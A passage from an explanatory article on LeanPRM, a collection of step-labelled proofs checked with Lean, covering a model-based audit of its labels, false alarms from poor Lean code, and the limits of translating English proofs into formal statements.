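Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked a sample of the labelled proofs by having Claude Opus 5 look for the first error without seeing the labels. It found an error in only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found none in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the disputed failures concerned the Lean code rather than the mathematics, so they removed those failure types from the collection. In the two largest types they kept, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

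If Opus 5 is right, over 40% of the flagged steps in those two types are false alarms. Opus 5 may have overlooked some real errors, and since it belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, it may miss the same errors they do. Still, the "correct" labels seem much more reliable than the "wrong" ones, because a complete proof that Lean accepts is valid, while a line may fail only because the model wrote poor code.

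Translation remains the weak point even for the correct labels, because Lean checks only the code and a language model judges whether the English means the same thing. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) avoids this problem by training on proofs written entirely in Lean, but its labels apply to code, not to the prose that most solvers write and most people read.

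Lean also needs a formal statement of the problem. LeanPRM's theorems come from existing collections of formal statements, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. The metal-fatigue question from the physics study would be hard to label with Lean. Lean could confirm that an answer follows from assuming one million load cycles or ten million, but an engineer would still have to decide which assumption is reasonable.
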